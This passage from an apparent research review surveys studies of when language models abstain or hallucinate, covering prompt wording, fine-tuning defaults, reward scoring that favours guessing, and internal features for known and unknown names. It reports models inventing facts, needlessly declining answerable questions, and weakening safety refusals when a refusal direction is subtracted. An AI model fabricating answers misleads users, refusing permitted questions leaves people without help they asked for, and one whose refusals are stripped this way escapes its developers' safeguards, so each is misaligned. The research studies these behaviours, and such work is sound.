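| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano, FLD | 61.9% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 47% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 32% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 26% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 24% | 15% |

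In every case, the model declined fewer problems than it seems to have been guessing on. Ling and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 nano on FLD as their clearest case against real uncertainty, because it declined more problems than it had previously got right. But without the extra option, it was right on only 52.5% of the problems it declined, no better than guessing.

By a rough estimate from the table, averaged over the six cases, the models declined about 57% of the problems on which they would have guessed, but also about 19% of those they could solve. If some wrong answers came from confident mistakes in reasoning, the models guessed less often than the table suggests.

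Models declined more often as the number of steps in the solution grew, with a Spearman correlation of 0.32. Longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake, so the correlation could reflect either real difficulty or how hard the problem looks. But models could decline more than 20% of the time even on problems with one to three steps.

The models chose a random word almost as often as "Unknown", which can also be read in two ways. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". It apparently inferred what the spare option might be for, as a person might in a badly designed test, so its choice could reflect real uncertainty.

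However, the models usually gave the wrong reason for declining. When they declined problems that had answers, Ling and colleagues asked whether this was because of the models' own limits or because the problem had no answer. The models chose the second explanation at least 94.6% of the time. They may have treated their failure to find a proof as a sign that none existed. They were much better at recognising problems that had no answer, choosing "Unknown" on 85% of those compared with 35% of the answerable ones.

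### One line in the prompt

Wording had an even larger effect in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which tested 12 versions of four small open models on short-answer questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The main prompt used a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a stated threshold. Under this rule, abstaining earns a score equal to the threshold.

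The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 questions, on average. Wherever the prompt states a threshold, it is 75%.

| Prompt | Abstention rate |
| --- | --- |
| No rule | 4% |
| The rule with "Keep your reply to a few words" | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The rule alone | 20% |
| The rule restated as penalties for wrong answers | 24% |
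| The rule reworded, with "I don't know" as the reply to give | 35% |
| No rule, with "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 54% |
| No threshold, but permission to say "I don't know" | 55% |
| The rule with "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

The "I abstain" line gives the model a way to decline and limits its reply to a few words. Giving it a way to decline probably matters more, because asking only for a short reply lowered abstention, while permission to say "I don't know" raised it.

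The threshold itself had little effect. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the model decline more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But in four other open models that abstained only 38% to 66% of the time, it rose by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

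Some models also declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which a model that applied the rule to a fixed estimate of its chances would never do. One version of OLMo 3 did this on 40% of the questions, and the average over the 12 versions was 13.5%.

Larger models may follow thresholds better than the models in Moon's study, which had at most 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose in the SimpleQA experiment, and so did four leading commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested.

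Wording largely determined how often the small models declined, but their choice of which questions to answer was far from random. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 75%, they answered only 9% of the questions but got 84% of those right. When told never to abstain, they got about 47% of all the questions right. So the line seems to have made the models much more cautious, but they could still pick out questions they were likely to get right.

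### Knowing what is hard for models in general

A model could pick those questions by detecting whether it knows the answer, or by having learned which questions language models tend to get wrong. Moon calls the second a difficulty prior and tested for it by training OLMo 3 7B to decline.

The training used 2,276 TriviaQA questions. To estimate how likely the model was to be right on each one, Moon asked it whether its own answer was true and recalibrated the result. Moon then trained the model to answer only when this estimate exceeded the threshold in the prompt, either 50% or 90%.

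Moon compared the trained model's choices with those of three alternatives, with each declining the same number of questions.

| Alternative | Did the trained model choose better? |
| --- | --- |
| A formula based on the dataset, the type of fact and the subject's popularity | Yes |
| A ranking by how often other models answer each question correctly | No |
| The same model trained on Qwen2.5's estimates instead of its own | No |

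The trained model had therefore learned more than which subjects are popular and which types of fact are easy. But it showed no sign of having learned anything specific to its own knowledge, since training it on another model's estimates worked just as well. Moon, following a rule fixed in advance, calls what it learned a difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge.

A difficulty prior can still be useful because models from different developers lack many of the same facts, as Aijaz and colleagues found. It would also make abstention look like a response to distance from training data. If most models' errors are mainly about facts that public text rarely covers, a model could decline questions about those facts without checking whether it can answer them correctly.

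The result may not apply to other models. When Moon repeated the training with Qwen2.5 7B, the model did learn better from its own estimates than from OLMo's, so it seems to have learned something about its own knowledge. That test used a single training run and 500 questions.

The behavior OLMo learned also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, which was not in the training, the model answered only 1% of the questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered at least 93%.

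## How does training decide what a model does with unfamiliar questions?

A model that lacks a fact can guess, hedge with a vaguer answer, or decline. Its response depends largely on training, especially on which replies training encouraged for questions the model couldn't answer. The question's unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't determine what the model does.

### A default response

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model answers an unfamiliar question with the kind of reply it learned during fine-tuning for questions whose answers it didn't know. In fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further on a smaller set of questions, each with a reply to imitate or a rule for scoring replies. When the model already has the relevant fact, fine-tuning can teach it to produce that fact. When it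 doesn't, it can still do better in training by learning what kind of reply such questions usually get.

They define this default as

*P*_unf = argmin_*P* Σ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, *s*ᵢ is the reply or scoring rule for example *i*, and *L* is the training loss, which is lower when the model does better. *P* is the same for every question, so *P*_unf is the best strategy for a model that must reply without seeing the question. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example replies, the loss is −log *P*(reply), so the total loss is lowest when each reply's probability equals its share of the examples.

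Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a model on the same 100 questions about the birthplaces of obscure people, none of which the model could answer before. For copy A, the training answers are the true birthplaces, which are London for 30 questions, Paris for 20 and a different city for each of the other 50. For copy B, the training answer is always "I don't know". Both copies are also trained on the same easy questions with correct answers.

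Copy A's default is then London with probability 0.30, Paris with 0.20 and each of the other 50 cities with 0.01. Copy B's default is always "I don't know". When asked for the birthplace of another obscure person, copy A will name a city and copy B will decline. If the new people come from the same mix of cities and copy A picks at random from its default, it will be right 0.30² + 0.20² + 50 × 0.01² = 13.5% of the time. Both copies will answer Florence when asked about Dante.

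Copy A learned to make up birthplaces even though every reply in its examples was true. A real model would probably guess a little better than copy A, because a Polish surname would make Warsaw more likely than London. But the new question is equally far from both copies' pretraining text, so distance can't explain why copy A guesses and the other copy declines.

### Experiments with Llama 2

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, using TriviaQA and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. To identify unfamiliar questions, they gave the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by each question. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than 6 were wrong. For MMLU, they counted it as unfamiliar if −log *p* was above 0.36, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This means *p*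 was below about 0.70, so the "unfamiliar" questions include some for which the pretrained model already gave the correct option the highest probability.

These scores measure what the model knows and don't compare the question with any training text. The experiments therefore test how missing knowledge leads to abstention, but not how well distance from the training data predicts missing knowledge.

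For MMLU, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of the model. In the first, the target answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both models gave the correct letter a higher probability on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the probabilities approached 25% for each letter in the first model, and 50% each for B and C in the second. Hard questions don't naturally favor B or C, so this preference must have come from the fine-tuning examples.

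For TriviaQA, they fine-tuned three versions:

| Replies in the fine-tuning examples | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
| --- | --- |
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More abstention |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | No change in how often the model declined |

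The control model was trained on as many "I don't know" replies as the model that learned to decline unfamiliar questions, but the replies were placed at random, and its abstentions had nothing to do with familiarity. So whether familiarity predicts abstention depends partly on training, and a weak correlation in GPT-4o doesn't imply a weak correlation in a model trained differently.

The experiments don't show that Llama 2 detects its own ignorance. The questions it gets wrong are often ones that look hard or that most models get wrong, and it could have learned to decline those. Ruling this out would have required a comparison like Moon's, in which OLMo learned to decline equally well from another model's estimates.

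### Rewards for guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kang and colleagues compared two scoring rules that both gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. One rule also gave −3 for abstaining, while the other gave 0.

A guess with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3 points on average. A blind guess among four options therefore averages −1.75 points, which is better than abstaining if abstaining loses 3 points but worse if it loses nothing. Consistent with this, as questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, and the model that lost nothing increasingly abstained. Both started from a model that earlier supervised training had taught to abstain about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA.

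The rule that penalises abstention gives 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 5 turns these into 1 and 0, so the best strategy is the same as when only correct answers count. The experiment therefore supports the argument by Kalai and colleagues that such scoring teaches models to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same argument when it launched *AA-Omniscience*.

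When a reply is longer than a few words, a model can also hedge by leaving out details. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to write one-sentence biographies and summaries of books and films, giving it 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. Checking every fact during training was too slow, so they used a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the score.

Reward models also had defaults for unfamiliar claims. One was trained on scored replies by GPT-3.5, which included true statements that Llama 2 could not verify, and it scored unfamiliar claims far too high. Another was trained on Llama 2's own replies, which were mostly false on unfamiliar subjects, and it did not overrate unfamiliar claims.

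| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| With the reward model based on GPT-3.5's replies | 53% | 54% |
| With the reward model based on Llama 2's own replies | 64% | 80% |

When describing the 1950s puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the more cautious reward model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets. So a developer who tries to penalise false statements may still reward them if the reward model can't detect them.

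All these results come from one small model from 2023, which the researchers fine-tuned for one narrow task at a time and tested on questions from the same source. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

### Tracing abstention to individual examples

A general-purpose assistant learns from a much more varied set of examples, and few of them are simply labelled "I don't know". Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the examples that most affect abstention in this more realistic setting. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more:

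*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

*θ* represents the model's parameters, *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the loss on example *z*, and *f* measures how likely the model is to abstain on 300 test questions, most of which have a false premise or no known answer. The gradients (∇) give the directions in which changing the parameters would increase *f* and *L* fastest, and *H* adjusts for how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. A positive score means giving the example more weight should make the model more likely to abstain.

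In one example with a negative score, the question is whether two pieces of music, "Luxaeterna" and "Shambala", are similar "or not something you know". The original reply compares them anyway and mentions "atmospheric and thematic similarities". This example is much like copy A's because it pairs an obscure question with a confident answer.

Luo and colleagues selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. They then retrained the model from the same starting point after deleting a selected set, doubling its weight, or replacing its replies with various ways of declining. Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing the replies with ways of declining clearly raised abstention, and rewriting them to encourage answering lowered it. The table shows how often four open models declined unanswerable questions.

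| Model | Original examples | Random 2.5% rewritten | Highest-scoring 2.5% rewritten | Lowest-scoring 2.5% rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The theory of a default response would predict that rewriting answers to unanswerable questions as "I don't know" works better than deleting those examples. Suppose a fine-tuning set includes 100 unanswerable questions, 90 with an answer and 10 with "I don't know". The model would then decline unanswerable questions 10% of the time by default. Deleting 25 of the 90 answered examples would raise this only to 10/75, or 13%, because 65 of the remaining 75 examples still teach the model to answer. Rewriting the same 25 would raise it to 35%.

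The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. Luo and colleagues report some loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and describe this drawback as minor, but their figures for recall, precision and accuracy imply that it was substantial. With the more effective of the two selected sets for each model, abstention rose from about 43% to 60% on unanswerable questions, and from roughly 13% to 26% on answerable ones. Average accuracy stayed at 67%. The rewritten examples made the models decline much more often, but only slightly better at choosing when to do so.

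The increase was largest for questions without a known answer and questions with false premises, the kinds used to calculate the influence scores. It was much smaller for subjective or underspecified questions. The study supports the idea that example replies set the default, but it didn't test obscure facts, so it doesn't show that unfamiliarity triggers that default.

### Training on a single example

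Changing when a model abstains can take even less data. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, changed this behavior with one arithmetic problem. The task is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the rate for the first 16 minutes is missing.

They trained three Qwen3 models that reason step by step. Each model's teacher was a frozen copy of itself. Only the teacher got a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. At each of ten training steps, the model in training wrote 32 replies to the payphone problem, and the researchers adjusted it to bring its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. This required no correct answer or label. They measured the gap with KL-divergence, which Yauney and colleagues used to compare word frequencies. For example, suppose that at some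 point in a reply the model gives 80% to a token that begins an invented rate and 20% to one that begins an abstention, and the teacher gives the reverse. The divergence is then 0.8 log 4 + 0.2 log ¼ = 0.83.

Li and Gu then tested the models on 744 questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. The table shows how often the models correctly abstained on the unanswerable ones.

| Model | Before training | With the instruction, no training | After training on 1,120 examples | After training on the payphone problem |
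| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 67.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 85.9% |

The 4B model's accuracy on answerable questions fell modestly, from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it wrongly declined 3.2% of them, up from none.

The increase in abstention depended on the missing rate. When the researchers restored it and repeated the training, the 4B model abstained on 45.8% of unanswerable questions, about the same as before training. The questions did not have to be mathematical, since five short non-mathematical questions with missing information also raised abstention, to 77% on average.

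The payphone problem was also an unusually good choice. The researchers trained the 4B model separately on six other unanswerable problems. Four of them led it to abstain on 80% to 83% of unanswerable questions, and the other two hardly changed its behavior. With those four, its overall accuracy was 81.7% to 83.9%, close to the 82.8% it reached with the 1,120 examples. One well-chosen example can do about as well as the large set, but the payphone problem's clear advantage may partly be luck.

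The large set also had a smaller share of unanswerable problems. About two fifths of its problems were answerable, and the model already mostly agreed with its teacher on those, so training on them changed it little. Training only on 672 unanswerable problems raised abstention to 83.4%.

The models could apparently recognise missing information in history and science before training, since one training problem can't have taught them to do so. Before training, the 4B model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a premise was missing, and in more than two fifths of those cases it invented an answer anyway. Training reduced this nearly tenfold, so it seems to have changed what the model did after recognising that a premise was missing.

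The result may not carry over to unfamiliar facts. Careful reading of the question reveals a missing rate but not a missing fact. Cheang and colleagues also found that factual errors based on strong associations were hard to train away.

### Different models on the same questions

Models that lack an answer respond differently from one another on *AA-Omniscience*, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine their behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For Gemini 4 Argon, this figure, called the hallucination rate, is 4%.

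Astra's accuracy is second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so its high rate doesn't mean that it knows little. Argon's results differ greatly from those of other accurate models. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) imply that Argon got 48% of the questions right and 2% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong, and declined or partly answered 17%. Argon was therefore right on about 96% of the questions it tried to answer in full, compared with 79% for Opus, but it attempted far fewer.

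Argon's exact rate depends on the version of the test. Before the October revision, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The revision removed easy questions, which lowered most models' net scores, but Argon's rose from 42 to 46. Argon's wrong answers may have been mostly on questions that other models found easy, or the model or its settings may have changed. The gap between Argon and OpenAI's models is large on both versions.

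These models also differ in their pretraining data and in which questions they miss, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of later training. A model that has learned more may also have more partly learned facts, which could lead it to guess more often. Gemini 4 Carbon fits this pattern, since it was right 10 percentage points more often than Argon and also had a higher hallucination rate. But Carbon's rate was still far below that of Opus, so a model can learn more without guessing on half of the questions it doesn't get right.

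Rates can also change quickly between one company's models. Artificial Analysis found that the large drop from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra came with only a modest increase in accuracy. On the revised test, the rate then rose from 50% in GPT-6 Astra to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data between these models, so post-training may not explain all of these differences. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 that share the same pretraining, and abstention still rose and fell from one stage of post-training to the next.

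## Do models detect unfamiliar names and facts internally?

Language models detect unfamiliar names internally. In several small models and one commercial model, researchers altered this internal signal and changed whether the model declined to answer. This is the best evidence for a version of the distance hypothesis in which the model computes familiarity itself, without a search engine or an outside embedding. There is weaker evidence that models detect unfamiliar facts about familiar names, and a model may recognise the name but make up the fact.

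### Features for known and unknown names

A single number in a hidden state rarely means anything by itself. To make hidden states readable, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction *d*ⱼ, and the hidden state *x* is approximately

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

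where *a*ⱼ is how active latent *j* is and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of active latents, so a latent often ends up responding to one recognisable thing. Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of *d*ⱼ to its hidden states, much as Kumaran and colleagues did with a direction for confidence.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that separate known names from unknown ones. They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

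They scored each latent by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, and reversed the subtraction for latents that mark unknown names. They then picked the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A latent that scored 0.9 on films but 0.1 on cities would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four types.

The best latents were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". The latents for unknown names were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

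To test whether these latents affect abstention, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. It declined some without steering. When the researchers added the unknown-name direction, it declined almost all, whatever the type of name. Adding the known-name direction reduced abstention only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

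The added directions were about twice as large as the hidden states, and steering this strong can have erratic effects. In one example, a Gemma model was asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. It named Berlin without steering and declined to answer at moderate strengths. At a higher strength, it called him a professional soccer player, although the dataset contained only basketball players.

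A second test avoids this problem because it adds nothing to the hidden states. The researchers edited Gemma's weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined far less often. This is strong evidence that Gemma normally uses the direction when it declines.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before Google trained it to act as an assistant, yet their directions controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Pretraining therefore seems to create the signal, and post-training connects it to declining. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 learned to decline unfamiliar questions only when the "I don't know" replies in its training were paired with unfamiliar questions.

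The signal also affects recall. In Gemma, some attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction also reduced their attention to known names, so steering may make a model decline partly by stopping it from retrieving the answer.

### A default of "can't answer"

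Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model. Its 30 million features play much the same role as latents. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt.

Haiku appears to decline by default. Almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activates features that in turn activate a group of "can't answer" features, and the model apologises unless something suppresses that group. The researchers traced what happens with three kinds of name.

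1. **A famous name.** They asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. His name activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".
2. **An unknown name.** They asked the same question about Michael Batkin. His name activates no "known answer" features, so nothing suppresses the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further. Other features still push Haiku to name a sport, but the push to decline is stronger.
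3. **A familiar name with an unknown fact.** They asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Haiku recognises his name, and the "known answer" features become active, though less than for Jordan. They partly suppress the default, and Haiku names a famous paper that he didn't write.

Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". Suppressing them strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt made it decline.

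Haiku also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, even though he has written papers. The mechanism therefore responds to what the model has learned about a person, not to whether an answer exists.

However, this evidence comes from a few hand-picked prompts. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the features' activity by much more than its normal level, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

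The results for Haiku and Gemma also differ. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline nearly everything, while adding the known-name direction did little. In Haiku, activating the "known answer" features was enough to produce an invented answer, but activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the question about Jordan. This could be because Haiku declines by default and Gemma answers by default, so steering changes a model's behavior only when it pushes against the default. But the two studies also used different methods and strengths of steering, so this explanation is uncertain.

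### Has the model seen this name before?

Ferrando and colleagues used the model's answers to decide which names counted as known, so their latents measure knowledge. They don't directly show that the model detects whether a name was in its training text. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) came closer to testing this by using Pythia, a family of models trained only on the Pile, a dataset researchers can search.

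They took real people, companies and products from a dataset based on Wikipedia, and had a language model invent a similar-sounding replacement for each name. For the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, for example, it would invent another Australian-sounding name. They counted how often a sample of the names occurred in the Pile. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times.

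The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate real names from invented ones using only the hidden state at the last token of the name. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90, and it did best just before the middle layer.

This result fits the idea that models represent whether a name was in their training text, but the probe may partly detect the style of names written by a language model, such as an unusually common first name with a plausible surname. Real names that don't occur in the Pile would be a better control. The new songs in the study by Ferrando and colleagues come closer to that, since people chose their titles. The probe also made only a yes-or-no distinction, so it doesn't show whether models represent how often a name appeared in their training text.

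Pythia did not use the signal to avoid false statements. When someone's birthplace is unknown, an ending such as "in his home country" can still be true. The researchers examined completions by two of the models, with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, and both usually named a specific place even for invented people. Larger models also gave higher probabilities to specific endings than to vague but correct ones, while smaller models did the reverse.

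That isn't surprising, because Pythia models were trained only to predict text, not to decline. Text about a person's birth usually names a place, so a specific guess is good prediction. No single experiment here connects training text, the internal signal and abstention. The Pythia study links training text to an internal signal but not to abstention. The experiments on Gemma and Haiku link an internal signal to abstention but don't measure training text, and the test on new songs measured only how active the latents were.

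### When a model detects the problem but answers anyway

Models trained as assistants can also fail to act on what they detect. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions have no definite answer, come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or require several documents, one of which is missing.

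The researchers measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first word:

*Δ*(*x*) = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

A positive *Δ* means the model leans towards answering. On one of the unanswerable questions, Qwen 3.5 4B had a *Δ* of 3.25. The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, so its best answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as its best abstaining one. Across all the models and questions, the sign of *Δ* matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

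The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones. This share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find which parts of the network set the margin, the researchers gave every attention head and MLP layer, the two main kinds of component, an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the tuning twice, first with pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close every gate. A component promotes answering if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and promotes abstention if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. These components made up a median of 5.2% of the total.

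Components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a preference for answering builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

Their other results suggest that weak correction is only part of the problem. The models answered 29.6% of the unanswerable test questions and declined 32.0% of the answerable ones. Moderately amplifying the abstention components reduced the first rate to 19.7% but raised the second to 41.5%. The models became more cautious without getting better at choosing when to decline, much as Gemma did when Kumaran and colleagues steered its confidence.

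Removing the components that promote answering unexpectedly made the models answer more often, with more flips from declining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%). It also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average. These components therefore seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, as well as pushing the model to answer.

A small network trained to read the components separately made better decisions than the margin, raising accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4% and cutting wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the test questions were unanswerable, as these figures imply, the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. Most of the improvement would then come from answering questions that the models had needlessly declined.

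The models therefore have more information about whether a question can be answered than they use. But none of these tests required a model to detect that it had never learned a fact. The researchers explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Is it the same signal as a safety refusal?

If models have one general signal for withholding an answer, altering it could change abstention without changing anything specific to missing knowledge. Three studies from 2026 compared abstention with safety refusal by calculating the cosine similarity between their directions. A behavior's direction is the average hidden state on questions that call for it minus the average on similar questions that don't.

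*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a large overlap, while *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found a small one. Lim and colleagues found an intermediate overlap that varies by model.

| Study | Questions that called for abstention | Models | Cosine similarity to safety refusal |
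| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Son and colleagues | Requests about invented or unsupported things, matched to sensitive requests | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a retrained version of each | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ordinary factual questions with an invented name | Qwen3 4B | 0.19 |

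A similarity of 0.19 is small but larger than chance would produce, since random directions in Qwen3 4B have similarities within about 0.02 of zero. The square of the similarity is the share of one direction that lies along the other. That share is under 4% for Itai and colleagues and 49% to 63% for Son and colleagues.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Son and colleagues matched their questions closely, so one version might ask for an invented person's phone number and the other for a real, sensitive target's. This controls for topic, but it makes their questions about missing knowledge sound like requests a model might refuse on safety grounds. They also kept only sets in which all six models refused both versions, so their directions may largely capture the act of refusing. Itai and colleagues started with ordinary questions, such as who wrote *Pride and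 Prejudice*, and replaced the real name with an invented one. They did not select questions by how the model replied, so their direction may capture more of the unfamiliar name and less of the refusal.

The two papers also calculate similarity differently. Son and colleagues report it at the layer where the two directions are most alike. Itai and colleagues compare a direction from layer 19 with one from layer 17, the layers where steering had the largest effect, and this may lower their figure.

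Even a small overlap can affect behavior. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen who plays "Susie Trenton", an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. At first, the model didn't recall the character. After they subtracted the *safety* direction, it named a made-up actress, "Emily Lacey". Conversely, Lim and colleagues found that suppressing abstention also weakened safety refusals.

The overlap is also uneven. Son and colleagues trained a probe to recognise safety refusals, and it identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and that later layers determine the reason.

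Different reasons for abstaining also partly share a direction. Lim and colleagues calculated directions for missing evidence, unsolvable problems and false premises, and found similarities of 0.24 to 0.57 between them. One common direction accounted for 55% to 67% of their combined squared length, whereas it would account for 33% if the three were unrelated. Adding this common direction made models decline 88% to 93% of ordinary trivia questions that they had answered before. For example, when asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), Llama replied that there was no record of any such person.

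Adding the common direction also made models decline open-ended conversational prompts, so it may represent a general tendency to withhold answers. This objection applies less to the latents found by Ferrando and colleagues, who chose them for distinguishing names in a base model rather than for producing abstention.

### Recognition and confidence

A recognition signal at a name can't show which facts about the person the model has learned. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a name can depend only on the words up to that point. The hidden state at "Obama" is therefore identical in "Barack Obama was born in" and "Barack Obama went to kindergarten at". Later parts of the network have to combine the name with the rest of the question, and in the Karpathy example they failed to detect that the fact was missing. The same failure could help explain why Llama 3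 made confident errors about popular people in the study by Cheang and colleagues.

Models do have signals that are closer to confidence in a particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues searched for latents whose activation, before a chat model began its answer, differed between questions it got right and questions it got wrong. In an earlier Gemma model, the best latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire. The researchers excluded questions that the model declined, so the result can't show how well recognition and confidence predict abstention on the same questions.

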